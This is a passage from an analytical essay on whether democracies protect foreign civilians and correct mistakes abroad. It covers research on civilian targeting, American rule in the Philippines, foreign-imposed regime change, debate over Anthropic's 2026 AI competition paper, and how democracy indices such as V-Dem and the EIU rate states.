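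No president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, although about 36,000 Americans died in the Korean War and 58,000 in Vietnam. Conscience, allies or fear of the Soviet Union may have held those presidents back, but these surveys give little reason to credit the voters. The United States and Iran went to war in 2026, and Iranian strikes had killed at least 18 American service members by the summer, according to Defense Priorities. Those losses are too small to present the public with the choice in the survey.

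### How democracies have fought

Governments can behave better than their voters would demand, so the record of actual wars matters more than the surveys. Several political scientists who have examined that record disagree about whether democracy made no difference to foreign civilians or made things worse for them.

Downes (2006), in *Desperate Times, Desperate Measures*, studied wars between states from 1816 to 2003 and found two main reasons why governments target civilians. Some want to annex land and remove the people living on it. Others are stuck in a long war of attrition and desperate to win while losing fewer of their own soldiers. His example of desperation is the British naval blockade that starved Germany in the First World War.

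Elections could do harm when a war becomes desperate, because a leader who needs votes has a strong reason to spare his own troops. Downes (2007) tested this in *Restraint or Propellant?* on the wars of 1900 to 2003. Democracies were significantly more likely than other states to kill more than 50,000 noncombatants. They killed more civilians in wars of attrition than in other wars, and in wars of attrition they killed about as many as autocracies did, perhaps more. He did not find that democracies had improved in recent wars. But few wars have killed more than 50,000 noncombatants, and the democracies in them were often rich countries with large navies and bomber fleets, so some of the difference may reflect their military capacity.

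Other researchers counted the civilians whom states killed intentionally in all wars between states over the same period, and found no evidence that regime type made a difference in either direction. Governments that had signed the Hague or Geneva conventions killed no fewer civilians than those that had not, and this was true of democracies as well. Leaving out both world wars did not change their results. They disagree with Downes partly because they measured differently. In his 2006 study he recorded only whether a state had targeted civilians and left out states that he judged unable to do so, while they counted deaths and included every state.

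Downes argued in *Targeting Civilians in War* (2008) that democracies show more restraint in wars they can win quickly, such as the 1991 Gulf War. He doubted that this restraint would last against a stronger enemy.

In *Victims of War*, a review of Downes's book, Strachan (2008) thought regime type mattered more than Downes allowed, though hardly in a way that helps defenders of democracy. The British hoped that hunger would make Germans overthrow the Kaiser, and in 1944 the Allies hoped that bombing would turn Germans against Hitler. Strachan concluded that democracies have attacked civilians partly because they believe that the people can remove tyrants. The Americans who blamed the Iranian people in 2015 believed something similar.

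Voters and reporters may not end bad wars sooner. In *Do Democracies Make Inferior Counterinsurgents?*, Lyall (2010) compared democracies with similar autocracies, using rebellions from 1800 to 2005, and found no relationship between democracy and how long wars against rebels lasted or who won. He was testing the common claim that democracies lose such wars because their publics tire of them. Earlier studies had looked only at democracies.

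More recent evidence on the other side concerns precision weapons, which AI is likely to improve. Bales and Mutschler (2025), in *A New Autocratic Way of War?*, argue that autocrats can deliberately use these weapons against civilians because they face no free press or elections that would hold them accountable. Their main case is Yemen, where Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates fought from 2015. In *How precision weapons make civilian suffering the point*, Bales and Mutschler count more than 25,000 air raids by 2022, over a third of which hit civilian sites such as farms, markets and waterworks. In Syria, the same two air forces flew under American command, with American intelligence and targeting rules, and kept more closely to military targets.

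The comparison favours democratic leadership, because outsiders in Syria seem to have been safer when a democracy set the rules. But the two monarchies also had much less at stake there than in Yemen, which borders Saudi Arabia. Democracies also sold them many of the aircraft and bombs they used in Yemen. In 2019, after listening to people speaking for Yemenis, both houses of the US Congress voted to end American support for that war, but President Trump vetoed the resolution and Congress could not override the veto.

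Bales and Mutschler acknowledge that Israel's war in Gaza looks like a counter-example. They reply that Israel's checks on its government have weakened, and note that V-Dem no longer rates the country a liberal democracy. This explanation could be right, but it reclassifies a state after it has behaved badly, so it needs independent support. They also mention other causes, such as Hamas's use of crowded cities and the trauma of its attack in October 2023.

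Research on civil wars fits their general idea better. Chae (2025), in *Military capacity and state-perpetrated killings during internal conflicts*, studied 60 governments from 1990 to 2011 and found that stronger armies kill more civilians where the killing has few political consequences, as in autocracies or when the victims belong to a different ethnic group from the rulers. Foreigners without a vote are in much the same position as such a group, even when the government is democratic.

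All these counts may be biased in favor of some governments. *The uncounted dead (2025)* shows that a widely used conflict database tends to record civilians killed by government air strikes and shelling as incidental deaths rather than as targets. Studies that rely on such records will probably make states with strong air forces look more restrained than they are.

### AI decisions and people without a vote

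In Bengal and South Africa, accountability at home helped people abroad only when someone saw the harm, could trace it to a government, and could reach the public that the government answered to. Stopping the harm also could not require voters to give up too much. Many decisions about AI will not meet these conditions.

Suppose an American-led coalition tightens its chip rules, and a hospital in Hanoi can no longer run a system that finds cancers early. Some patients will die who would have lived, but no doctor can say which ones, so newspapers will have no identifiable victims to report on. American voters will hear more about the rule from American chip and cloud companies that are losing sales than from the hospital. Like Mill's settlers, these companies have better access to the governing country, because they have lobbyists in Washington and share a language with Congress. They may even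 argue for what the hospital wants. But they would make the same argument for a customer in the security police, so a government cannot rely on them to represent Vietnamese patients.

If voters tolerate the killing of foreigners mainly to save their own soldiers, an army that sends AI-controlled machines instead of people should face less pressure to bomb cities, which fits Downes's finding about desperation. But voters notice wars largely through their own dead. Americans turned against the Vietnam War as American losses mounted, and a war fought by machines could go on for years with hardly anyone at home asking about it.

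Reporters can photograph a bombed house but cannot see why software listed it as a target. Bales and Mutschler describe how Israel combined AI-assisted targeting in Gaza with a high tolerance for civilian deaths. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* (2026) warns that phrases such as "precision targeting" make violence seem more acceptable. People who believe the machine is accurate may ask fewer questions about whom it hit. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) expects American and Israeli reliance on military AI to push rivals towards similar weapons and to increase harm to civilians.

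A coalition might do better than a single democracy, because a Dutch or Japanese newspaper could expose what an American one missed. Outside pressure helped in Yemen. After Saudi agents murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi in 2018, foreign governments and the press watched the war more closely, and attacks on civilians declined for a time. But The MIT Press Reader's *What Public Opinion Says About the Use of Nuclear Weapons* suggests that people tend to judge violence by friendly countries more leniently than violence by others. If so, allies will criticize one another less strongly than neutral countries would.

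Democracies still have one advantage over autocracies here. A Vietnamese doctor with evidence against an American rule can take it to an American newspaper, a member of Congress or sometimes a court, and some of them may pursue it. She could not do the same in Beijing. This gives her a reason to prefer that the United States hold the power, provided that she can get a hearing. Americans affect how easily she can get one, for example through how much they keep secret and whether their courts will hear foreigners.

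American surveillance law suggests how such access comes about. Since 2008 intelligence agencies have been able to collect the messages of foreigners abroad from American companies without a warrant for each person, which they may not do to Americans. American voters did little to change this on foreigners' behalf. In 2020 the European Union's highest court struck down an agreement that let companies send Europeans' personal data to the United States, partly because Europeans had no proper remedy against American surveillance. Two years later President Biden set up a review court to hear complaints from people in countries that the American government approves. The first countries it approved were all European. Unlike Vietnam, Europe could threaten to cut off data that American companies needed.

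## Whether democracies correct the mistakes they make in other countries

American voters have often changed their country's conduct abroad without thinking much about foreigners, as Popper's argument from error correction allows. At home, correction happens roughly like this:

1. A policy hurts people, and they complain.
2. Reporters, judges and opposition politicians find out whether the complaint is true.
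3. Voters who believe it can dismiss the government.
4. The next government drops the policy, partly because it fears the same fate.

Every step in correcting a mistake is likely to work less well when the policy hurts people in another country, partly because they cannot vote and partly because reporters abroad depend more on officials, who prefer to describe progress. In 2019, eighteen years into the war in Afghanistan, the Washington Post published interviews in which American officials and officers had told government auditors that the war was going much worse than public statements suggested. The newspaper had to sue to get the interviews.

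Ending a failing occupation can also do a leader more political damage than continuing it, because a president who ends it takes the blame for the collapse, while one who continues can leave it to a successor. Four American presidents conducted the war in Afghanistan. When Joe Biden ended it in August 2021, his approval rating fell below 50% and stayed there, though inflation probably did more to keep it down. Biden and Donald Trump had both promised to leave, so voters eventually got what they asked for. The withdrawal spared Americans further losses, but as Haass (2026) points out in *The Trouble With Regime Change*, the Taliban who returned to power were the same ones the Americans had dislodged in 2001.

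Voters act much faster when a mistake affects them directly. The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026, and Iran responded by striking targets across the region and blocking shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, which drove up energy prices around the world. In November, just over eight months after the attack, the Democrats won both houses of Congress. *Iran achieved regime change in America* (Cole, 2026) quotes Trump as saying, "I think a part of it was Iran". But the same strikes might have lost him few votes if the strait had stayed open, however many Iranians they had killed.

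### Governing the Philippines

From 1898 to 1946 the United States claimed and governed the Philippines, whose people could not vote for its president or Congress. Spain gave up the islands after losing a war with the United States. Emilio Aguinaldo, who had led a Filipino revolt against Spain, declared independence and expected American support, but his forces and the Americans began fighting in February 1899. The Office of the Historian's *The Philippine-American War, 1899–1902* puts the dead at more than 4,200 Americans, 20,000 Filipino fighters and as many as 200,000 Filipino civilians. The historian Daniel Immerwahr thinks the war killed more people than the American Civil War (Immerwahr (2020), in *Philippine Independence in U.S. History*).

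In *Senate speeches on US rule in the Philippines* (Beveridge and Hoar, 1900), two Republican senators argued about the occupation while the war was going on. Albert Beveridge said that Filipinos could not govern themselves because they were "not of a self-governing race". He also blamed three centuries of Spanish misrule, an institutional cause that left room for improvement, but he did not expect improvement soon because he thought the Anglo-Saxons had needed a thousand years to learn self-government. He added that the islands would give American merchants a base for trade with China. George Hoar replied that he had listened in vain for the words right, justice, duty and freedom.

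The Republican platform for the 1900 presidential election did not use race to justify ruling the Philippines. It promised Filipinos "the blessings of liberty and civilization" and as much self-government as was "consistent with their welfare and our duties" (Republican Party, 1900). President McKinley had already instructed his officials to give the islands most of the American Bill of Rights. His party was defending the same policy by appealing to inborn race in the Senate and to unfinished institutions in the campaign. A Filipino under American rule would have had trouble telling which of these reasons lay behind it.

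In its platform, the Democratic Party (1900) called imperialism the "paramount issue" of the campaign and promised the Philippines independence, on the principle that government without consent is tyranny. The party also claimed that Filipinos "cannot be citizens without endangering our civilization" and demanded that the United States keep excluding Chinese immigrants. Its candidate, Bryan (1900), described the election in *Imperialism* as a contest between democracy and organised wealth, and argued that if capable peoples may seize and govern incapable ones, government rests on brute force alone.

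Bryan lost the 1900 election by more than he had lost in 1896. It is hard to know what voters thought of the war in the Philippines, because they were also choosing between gold and silver money in a prosperous year. Elections in general have this weakness as a way to correct mistakes abroad, since people who dislike a foreign policy will usually put up with it from a party they prefer on taxes or wages.

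Publicity corrected some of the army's conduct. The Senate held hearings in 1902, and a court martial convicted a general who had told his men to kill and burn on the island of Samar, though it only admonished him. Americans took much longer to settle whether they should govern the Philippines at all. In 1908 William Howard Taft, who had been governor there and was about to become president, doubted that Filipinos would be ready for independence within two generations.

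Woodrow Wilson, a Democrat, won the presidency in 1912, and in 1916 the Senate narrowly passed a bill to free the Philippines within four years. Thirty Democrats helped defeat it in the House of Representatives. They had some encouragement from the nationalist leader Manuel Quezon, who demanded independence in public but told his American contacts in private that he didn't mean it. He feared that the islands would lose their American market and could not defend themselves. So even the best-placed Filipino spokesman gave Washington a confusing account of what Filipinos wanted.

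Congress instead passed the Jones Act, which promised independence "as soon as a stable government can be established" but did not define stability. Wilson told Congress in 1920 that the Filipinos had met the condition, but independence did not follow. The Philippine legislature petitioned for independence in 1925. The next year it voted to hold a plebiscite, which would have shown Americans what ordinary Filipinos thought of independence, but the American governor, Leonard Wood, vetoed it, according to the University of Central Arkansas' *United States/Philippines (1898-1946)*.

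The petition had not won the Philippines independence, but the Depression gave Congress economic reasons to grant it. American beet farmers wanted to shut out Philippine sugar, which entered the country largely free of duty, and West Coast trade unions wanted to shut out Filipino workers. Congress could do both if the Philippines became a foreign country. In 1934 it passed an act that set a ten-year timetable for independence and cut Filipino immigration to 50 people a year. One senator admitted in the debate that his colleagues were not interested in Filipino liberty, and the Philippine legislature remarked that Americans wanted independence *from* the Philippines. Immerwahr cites the political scientist Thomas Pepinsky, who concluded that Congress did not free Puerto Rico and Hawaii as well because the owners of their sugar plantations were mostly Americans from the mainland.

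Even the 1934 act was not binding. A president could intervene if the islands' government failed, or decline to proclaim independence. By 1946 the reasons for the promise had also disappeared, because sugar was scarce and the American military wanted bases in Asia. Officials had drafted three orders to dissolve the Philippine government. But Roosevelt had refused to reconsider, and Truman proclaimed independence on the promised day. Immerwahr explains this mainly by foreign opinion. Japan had occupied the islands during the war and granted them formal independence in 1943, so the United States would have looked worse than its enemy if it had offered less. Paul McNutt, the senior American official in Manila, had opposed independence, but he wrote that "we cannot afford to disappoint the hopes of a billion people".

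| Year | What changed for Filipinos | Who pushed for it | Main motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900 | Nothing | Bryan's Democrats | Consent of the governed, mixed with racial fear |
| 1916 | A promise without a date | Wilson and part of his party | Dislike of empire |
| 1934 | A date, with loopholes | Beet growers and trade unions | Protection from Philippine sugar and workers |
| 1946 | Independence | Presidents Roosevelt and Truman | America's reputation in Asia |

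Democratic institutions deserve part of the credit. The opposition party kept calling the annexation a blunder until it won, and both acts passed when it controlled Congress. But correcting the error took 48 years, and American voters never chose a government mainly in order to free the Philippines. The press had helped to expose cruelty in 1902, but 92% of nearly three hundred major newspapers surveyed in 1931 and 1932 opposed independence. The pressure that finally worked came from American farmers who were losing money and from foreigners whom Washington needed to impress.

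The United States also kept large bases in the islands. The last American troops left in 1992, after the Philippine Senate rejected a new treaty. Filipinos could correct this arrangement themselves because by then they elected the senators who decided on it.

### Replacing other countries' governments

After 1946 the United States annexed little, but it often tried to decide who would govern other countries. When one government forcibly removes another state's leader but leaves the state formally independent, political scientists call it foreign-imposed regime change. These interventions are a good test of whether democracies correct their mistakes, because governments have tried them many times and the results are public.

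Monten and Downes (2013), in *Forced to Be Free?*, examined seventy twentieth-century cases in which foreign intervention removed a country's leader, to see whether the countries became democracies. A simple success rate would mislead because interveners tend to choose weak and poor states, which are the easiest to overthrow but unlikely to become democracies anyway. The study therefore compared these countries with similar ones whose leaders had not been removed, so that a poor, divided country counts against intervention only if it did worse than other poor, divided countries.

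Monten and Downes report in the Belfer Center's *Why Foreign-Imposed Regime Change Is Rarely a Path to Democracy* that regime change brought little democratic improvement on average. Replacing only the leader was the least promising method. Building new institutions, for example by sponsoring elections, worked only where conditions already favoured democracy: a developed economy, a fairly homogeneous society and some past experience of representative government. Democracies did no better than autocracies at bringing democracy through regime change, and the United States did no better than other democracies.

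West Germany and Japan are the standard examples on the other side. Both became stable democracies under occupation, and the Americans did much to make that happen. But both were industrial countries with little ethnic division, and both had held elections before their dictatorships. France, Belgium and the Netherlands, which the Allies also freed, returned to the democracy they had before. Panama is a harder case for the sceptics. American troops invaded in 1989 and installed the winner of that year's annulled presidential election, and the country has held competitive elections ever since.

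Mark Peceny, who has written a book on American attempts to spread democracy by force, accepted most of Monten and Downes's argument in *Article Review 26* (2014) but doubted that their list of cases was complete. He noted that their full data set, which covers 107 regime changes since 1816, leaves out peace settlements such as the one that ended the Bosnian war, and American pressure on friendly autocrats, as in El Salvador in the 1980s. Including these might make intervention look better, although the data set also omits failed attempts, which would make it look worse. He pointed out that efforts to build institutions were associated with more democracy across all 6,618 observations. In the matched comparison the link was weaker, and chance alone could produce one as strong almost one time in ten. It seems fair to conclude that such efforts sometimes help, and that nobody has shown they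 help reliably in the countries where governments are most tempted to try them.

Regime change also does badly by the interveners' own standards. Downes (2023), in *Catastrophic Success*, studied two centuries of cases and found that regime change makes civil war more likely and does not make conflict between the intervener and the target less likely. He wrote in a 2011 essay, which appears in Bunk's *Regime Change Doesn't Work*, that more than 40% of target states had a civil war within ten years. NDTV's *A History Of US-Led Regime Changes And Their Disastrous Consequences* gives a figure of about a third. Some of these countries would have had civil wars anyway, so the percentages matter less than Downes's comparisons with countries that had no regime change.

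Most American attempts were secret. O'Rourke (2018), in *Covert Regime Change*, searched government archives and counted 64 covert attempts and 6 overt ones between 1947 and 1989. In Rovner, Grauer and colleagues (2021), in *Roundtable 13-3*, Ryan Grauer summarises what became of them:

- Only 39% of the covert attempts replaced the leader.
- The United States was most likely to succeed against weak states that were both democracies and its own allies.
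- Where it succeeded, the new government was no less likely to get into a military dispute with the United States over the next decade.
- Where it failed, the surviving government was considerably more likely to do so.
- The countries it targeted were more likely to suffer civil war or mass killing afterwards.

Grauer found it puzzling that the United States persisted for forty years with a strategy that usually failed. Joshua Rovner suggested that leaders will accept a low chance of success if they can deny responsibility for failure. This is the clearest way democratic correction breaks down abroad, because voters can't dismiss a government for something they don't know it did. A Senate committee exposed several assassination plots in 1975, and President Ford banned political assassination the next year. But by the early 1980s the government was secretly arming rebels in Nicaragua.

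In his proposal on AI, Amodei suggests that democracies use their intelligence services against autocracies, which comes close to recommending the operations that O'Rourke counted. He may have had sabotage of AI programmes in mind rather than coups, but both would escape the scrutiny by voters that is supposed to make democracies safe. In *I'm a Progressive Internationalist, Not a 'Liberal Hawk'* (McFaul 2026), Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, argues that the United States should promote democracy by peaceful means, which he distinguishes from invasion. The research on imposed regime change does not count against his approach, and voters can hold their government to account when it openly supports foreign newspapers or election monitors.

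Researchers in free societies had found that forcible regime change rarely works, but publishing the finding did not stop the next attempts. In late 2025 Downes and O'Rourke warned in *The Regime Change Temptation in Venezuela* that overthrowing President Nicolás Maduro would probably end badly. American forces seized him in January 2026. The attack on Iran followed in February, and Trump gave regime change as one reason for it. By July Galen Jackson was arguing in *An Unlearned Lesson* (2026) that the lesson of the record in the Middle East had not been learned. Open criticism produces knowledge, but a government has little reason to use it until its own voters are harmed by the results.

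### A lead that lasts

In its May 2026 policy paper, Anthropic describes a chance to "lock in" a lead of 12 to 24 months over China. The plan is less permanent than that phrase suggests, since Anthropic denies that there is a finish line after which one side has won, and a country two years behind would still have capable models of its own. But in the scenario Anthropic hopes for, the lead is growing by 2028 and reinforces itself. It attracts partners, who enlarge the market for American AI and the coalition that sets the rules, and the larger coalition strengthens the lead. Anthropic's other scenario is a close race with China. The paper includes no scenario in which democracies lead comfortably and write bad rules.

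If that happened, who would make them notice? In the Philippines, rivals helped. Washington kept its promise of independence in 1946 because Japan had made Asians a competing offer, however cynical, and communist armies were also offering them liberation. Without those rivals, McNutt's billion people would have mattered less to Washington.

Foreign customers who can switch suppliers also put pressure on a government to correct its mistakes. If a hospital in Hanoi finds an American rule unreasonable, Washington may ignore its complaint but will notice if it buys a Chinese system instead. In Anthropic's preferred scenario, Chinese companies sell to few countries outside a narrow group of autocracies, and all the leading laboratories are American. The hospital could still switch between American companies, but all of them would be under the same American law. Anthropic recommends exporting American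 AI partly because "locking in" its infrastructure abroad would keep Chinese companies out. That is a sensible aim for a competitor, but it would also remove one of the few ways in which people without a vote can tell a government that it has made a mistake.

Rivalry causes mistakes as well as exposing them. Cold War competition made Washington care about opinion in Asia, but it also drove most of the 70 attempts at regime change, which O'Rourke attributes to fears for national security. A country with a secure lead might act more calmly, as Anthropic's case for a comfortable lead assumes. But the United States had no serious rival when it invaded Iraq in 2003, so a secure lead does not reliably produce restraint. History does not clearly show whether rivalry does more to cause mistakes or to expose them.

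Whether a leader corrects itself also depends on how it treats critics. About two weeks after Anthropic published its paper, Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, accused the company of religious dogma, including "an unwillingness to consider contradictory evidence". His essay, ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*, challenges seven of the paper's assumptions. These are the most important for the question of correction:

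- **The deadline.** In January 2025 Amodei expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027, and now the company expects it by 2028. Ding's complaint is that the recommendation stays the same while the date moves.
- **The speed of adoption.** Anthropic wrote that a military could field a new AI capability in weeks. Ding's research on earlier general-purpose technologies found that they took decades to spread, and that electricity changed armies gradually, mostly through communications and logistics.
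- **China's ability to adopt.** Anthropic fears that China would use near-equal models more effectively. Ding replies that Chinese businesses use cloud computing at half the American rate.

If he is right about the speed, the case for chip controls changes. The controls hold China back over two years, but over ten or more they may also push it to build its own chip industry and supply chains that Washington cannot control. The United States would then have used its leverage early.

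The charge of ignoring evidence goes too far on that last point, because Anthropic itself raised the worry about Chinese self-sufficiency. It answered that Beijing had launched its big chip programmes years before the controls and that Huawei was likely to fall even further behind Nvidia in 2027. It also cited executives at Chinese laboratories who named the shortage of chips as a main constraint. Ding's criticism is stronger on safety talks. Anthropic holds that China will cooperate best when the United States is far ahead, but it did not weigh the possibility that tighter controls would make Beijing less willing to talk.

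A reader who admired Ding's book replied in the comments that Ding had not taken seriously the prospect of very rapid progress, especially if AI systems begin to improve themselves. Anthropic's own example supports this objection. Using Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Software companies can adopt AI faster than armies or hospitals can, so Ding may be right about much of the economy but wrong about cyberattacks.

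Ding also remarked that many of the people best qualified to criticise the company now work for it or hope to. That is a problem for any democracy that relies on a few companies for its understanding of AI, because its officials can only correct a policy if somebody outside those companies knows enough to tell them it is failing. Anthropic could help, with little effort, by naming in advance the evidence that would lead it to recommend looser controls.

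### When an autocracy makes the mistakes

Ding could mock the China policy of one of America's most valuable companies and go on teaching. A scholar in Beijing who mocked the Communist Party's AI strategy would take a much greater risk, and defenders of democratic leadership can argue that this difference outweighs any flaw in American policy.

The strongest evidence that democracies correct mistakes better than autocracies comes from China's domestic policy. In 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the Great Leap Forward, Mao Zedong's attempt to industrialise the countryside by force. Mao dismissed him and continued the policy, local officials learned to report good harvests even when crops failed, and tens of millions of people starved before the Party changed course. An autocracy can sometimes reverse a policy quickly. In December 2022 the Chinese government dropped most of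 its strict Covid controls within weeks of street protests, but by then it had kept them in place for nearly three years.

Democracies and dictatorships are much closer in how well they correct mistakes abroad than in how well they correct mistakes at home. Portugal's dictatorship fought to keep its African colonies from 1961 until 1974, when officers tired of the war overthrew it, whereas democratic France gave up Algeria after less than eight years of war. But the Soviet Union withdrew from Afghanistan after nine years, while the United States took twenty.

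AI could widen the gap, because autocracies have corrected themselves mainly when people refused to go along. Portuguese officers mutinied, and Chinese protesters filled the streets faster than the police could clear them. If AI replaces human enforcers, as Anthropic fears, an autocrat's worst decisions about AI could last as long as he wanted. There is therefore more reason to believe that an autocracy's mistakes with AI would be harder to reverse than the foreign policy record alone provides.

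Democracies' ability to correct their mistakes is a good reason to want them ahead in AI, but a much weaker reason to want every other country to depend on American systems. A country that could run a somewhat older American model on its own computers, under its own courts, could reject a bad rule from the US government without losing the AI its hospitals rely on, and the US government would find that refusal hard to overlook.

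## Who decides which states count as democracies

A rule that gives democracies more say over AI requires someone to decide which states are democracies. When Japan reformed its laws to meet the standard of civilization, the European governments that had set the standard also judged whether Japan had met it. Today several research organisations rate nearly every country and publish their methods, which is an improvement. But they disagree about some of the states that a coalition on AI would most want as members, and governments choosing their partners are free to ignore the ratings.

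### How two indices draw the line

The V-Dem Institute, at the University of Gothenburg, draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, who rate states on over 600 attributes. It combines their answers into indices from 0 to 1. *Regimes of the World (RoW)* (Lührmann, Tannenberg and Lindberg, 2018) uses two of these indices to sort states into classes. The first index covers elections, the right to vote, and the freedom to speak and organise. The second covers how far courts, the legislature and the law restrain the executive.

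- **Closed autocracy:** there are no multiparty elections for the executive.
- **Electoral autocracy:** such elections take place, but they are not free and fair, or the state scores 0.5 or less on the electoral index.
- **Electoral democracy:** the elections are free and fair, and the state scores above 0.5.
- **Liberal democracy:** the state also scores above 0.8 on the index of restraints, and passes tests of access to justice and predictable law enforcement.

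The other widely used index comes from the EIU, the research arm of the company that publishes The Economist. EIU's *Democracy Index 2025* (2026) rates 167 countries from 0 to 10 on elections, the working of government, political participation, political culture and civil liberties, and averages the five scores. According to The Common Sense's *Global Democracy Slide Pauses in 2025*, a country scoring above 8 is a full democracy, 6 to 8 a flawed democracy, 4 to 6 a hybrid regime, and below 4 an authoritarian regime.

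The methods can give different answers about the same country. When an index averages its components, high turnout can make up for a harassed press. V-Dem partly multiplies the components of its electoral index, so a low score on one reduces what the others contribute. The EIU gives India 6.96, which makes it a flawed democracy, while V-Dem classes it as an electoral autocracy. They disagree in the same way about Singapore, Thailand and the Philippines, which has an EIU score of 6.31 according to BusinessWorld's *Philippines slides 11 spots in EIU democracy ranking* (2026). The EIU is stricter on Kenya and Nepal, which it calls hybrid regimes and V-Dem counts as democracies.

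V-Dem found 87 democracies among 179 states at the end of 2025. According to Democracy Without Borders, the EIU counted 80 among its 167, and Freedom House, an American organisation that rates political rights and civil liberties, found 106 electoral democracies among 195.

V-Dem acknowledges a grey zone of 21 countries that measurement error could have placed on the wrong side of the line between democracy and autocracy. The true number of democracies could therefore be anywhere from 74 to 95. A coalition that used V-Dem's four regime classes to admit only democracies would also be relying on a classification that V-Dem's steering committee does not officially endorse, although it does endorse the main indices.

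### The United States and India in the latest editions

Pew Research Center's *Multiple indicators show a decline in the health of America's democracy* collects ratings of the United States that range from "Free" to not a democracy.

| Rater | Latest American score | Change | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-Dem | 0.57 out of 1 | Down from 0.75 in a year | Electoral democracy |
| EIU | 7.65 out of 10 | Down from 7.85 in a year | Flawed democracy |
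| Freedom House | 81 out of 100 | Down from 84 in a year | Free |
| Polity | +5 in 2020, on a scale from −10 to +10 | Down from +10 in 2015 | "No longer considered a democracy" (January 2025) |

Polity, the data set Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues used to study repression, has lacked steady funding and no longer issues annual updates, so its rating deserves less weight. The V-Dem and EIU rankings are harder to reconcile because they cover the same year. The United States fell from 20th to 51st on V-Dem's ranking and from 28th to 34th on the EIU's.

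Much of the drop in V-Dem's score for the United States comes from its rating of Congress. The score for legislative checks on the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61, the lowest in over a century, because experts judged that Congress had become unlikely to investigate illegal conduct by the executive. The EIU also lowered its scores for the working of government and civil liberties, but stressed that the courts had held up. Both editions came out before this year's midterms. V-Dem rates elections only in the years they happen, so its 2025 score for elections still reflects the free and fair vote of 2024. The opposition's victory last month is good evidence that Americans can still remove their representatives, and it may raise the next score.

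The research on repression supports admitting only full liberal democracies, but on V-Dem's list that stricter standard would exclude the United States, Britain, Canada and Israel. V-Dem marks all four as possible liberal democracies, so small changes in the data could readmit them.

India's classification affects the global figures even more. V-Dem estimates that 26% of the world's people live in democracies, and counting India as a democracy would raise that to about 44%. India's government rejects the downgrade, and in 2021 its foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, dismissed such raters as "self-appointed custodians of the world". He was deflecting criticism, since the raters cited specific restrictions on the press and civil society. But his complaint that they appointed themselves would be fair if their scores decided whether India could buy chips.

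Scholars have also questioned the ratings. *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (Little and Meng, 2024) used measures that need less judgement, such as how often ruling parties lose elections, and found little sign of a worldwide decline over the previous decade. It suggested that gloomy news might be making expert raters harsher. Researchers at V-Dem replied that today's leaders seldom cancel elections and weaken democracy in ways such measures miss. Both could be right about part of the record, since a president's refusal to obey court orders would not show up in a count of election results.

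### Definitions that follow friendships

In *The Subjectivity of the "Democratic" Peace* (1995), the political scientist Ido Oren argued that American scholars had changed what they meant by democracy as their country's friends and enemies changed. He argued that this makes the claim that democracies do not fight one another partly circular. On his account, the states counted as democracies are peaceful towards America because scholars have come to define democracy by what America and its friends have in common.

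Oren's main example is imperial Germany. John Burgess, who built up the study of politics at Columbia University in the late nineteenth century, had trained in Germany and admired its constitution. He grouped Germany with Britain and the United States as "Teutonic" nations, which he thought had a special gift for government and a duty to rule peoples who lacked it. Woodrow Wilson, then a professor, also admired German government. By Oren's account, he ranked Germany among the most politically advanced states, above some that scholars now code as democracies of the time. In 1917, as president, Wilson led the United States into war against Germany to make the world "safe for democracy" and called its rulers autocrats.

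Germany's constitution had barely changed between Burgess's praise and the war, although the behaviour of Germany's rulers had. Oren concluded that Americans later stressed the features that separated them from Germany, such as a government that answers to elected politicians, and forgot those they had once admired, such as an able and law-abiding civil service.

Scholars who use fixed criteria reply that Wilson's opinion doesn't matter, because they write down the rules first and apply them to every state in every year. All adult men in Germany could vote for parliament, but parliament could not dismiss the chancellor, who answered to the Kaiser. A coder who knew nothing about the war would therefore still rate Germany below Britain and France in 1914. Michael Doyle, whose 1983 articles revived the idea of a democratic peace, had already treated Germany as a hard case because its citizens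 had some control over domestic law but almost none over foreign policy.

The reply answers the charge of changing the verdict on one country after a quarrel, but it doesn't address who wrote the rules. Polity's scores don't measure how many people may vote, and they gave the United States top marks for most of the period when Southern states kept Black citizens from the polls. V-Dem counts the right to vote, and notes that most analysts date real American democracy from 1965. By that test, the United States conducted two-thirds of its twentieth-century foreign policy before it was fully democratic.

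There is some evidence that alliances and partnerships have affected ratings. *Comparing Freedom House Democracy Scores to Alternative Indices and Testing for Political Bias* (Steiner, 2016) found that Freedom House favoured American allies before 1988, with weaker evidence for later years. Although Freedom House long drew most of its income from the American government, its *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) reports that the United States has lost 12 points since 2005, more than any other country it rates Free except Nauru and Bulgaria. V-Dem classifies India as an autocracy even though the American government seeks it as a partner. Oren's suspicion applies much more to the scholars of 1917 than to the indices of 2026. It applies even more to governments, which will choose the members.

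### Accreditation instead of a league

Between 2006 and 2008, American politicians and scholars from both parties proposed a League, or Concert, of Democracies. John McCain, the Republican candidate for president in 2008, wanted it to act where the United Nations failed. Others hoped it would restrain the United States, since a president might listen to fellow democracies more than to a Security Council where China and Russia have vetoes.

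In *An International Organization for Democracies*, Fearon (2009) sums up the main objections to a league of democracies. Thomas Carothers, an expert on democracy promotion, thought that most of the world would see the league as cover for American intervention, and that Washington would bend the entry rules to keep out democracies it disliked. Stephen Stedman and Charles Kupchan objected, as Buchanan and Keohane also would, that the league would antagonise autocracies whose help democracies need.

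Kishore Mahbubani, a former Singaporean ambassador to the United Nations, also objected in *The Dangers of Democratic Delusions* (2009) that states put geopolitics ahead of regime type. During the Cold War, the United States sided with communist China and with Pakistan's generals against democratic India. European governments punished the soldiers who overturned an election in Myanmar but not those who did so in Algeria, because they feared an influx of migrants. He suggested asking the 90% of humanity who live outside the West whether they wanted such a league.

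His alternative, the UN General Assembly, is less democratic than he suggested. He compared it to a national parliament, but its members represent governments, many of them unelected. His historical account is still hard to dispute, and it leads to the testable prediction that a club of democracies will make exceptions for useful autocracies.

Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, agreed with the critics that a league to approve wars was a bad idea. He added that it could speed the spread of nuclear weapons, because governments that fear foreign intervention have more reason to arm. But he wanted more democracies in the world, and proposed an accreditation body in place of the league. It would work roughly like this:

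1. Member states agree on a charter that sets out what counts as electoral democracy.
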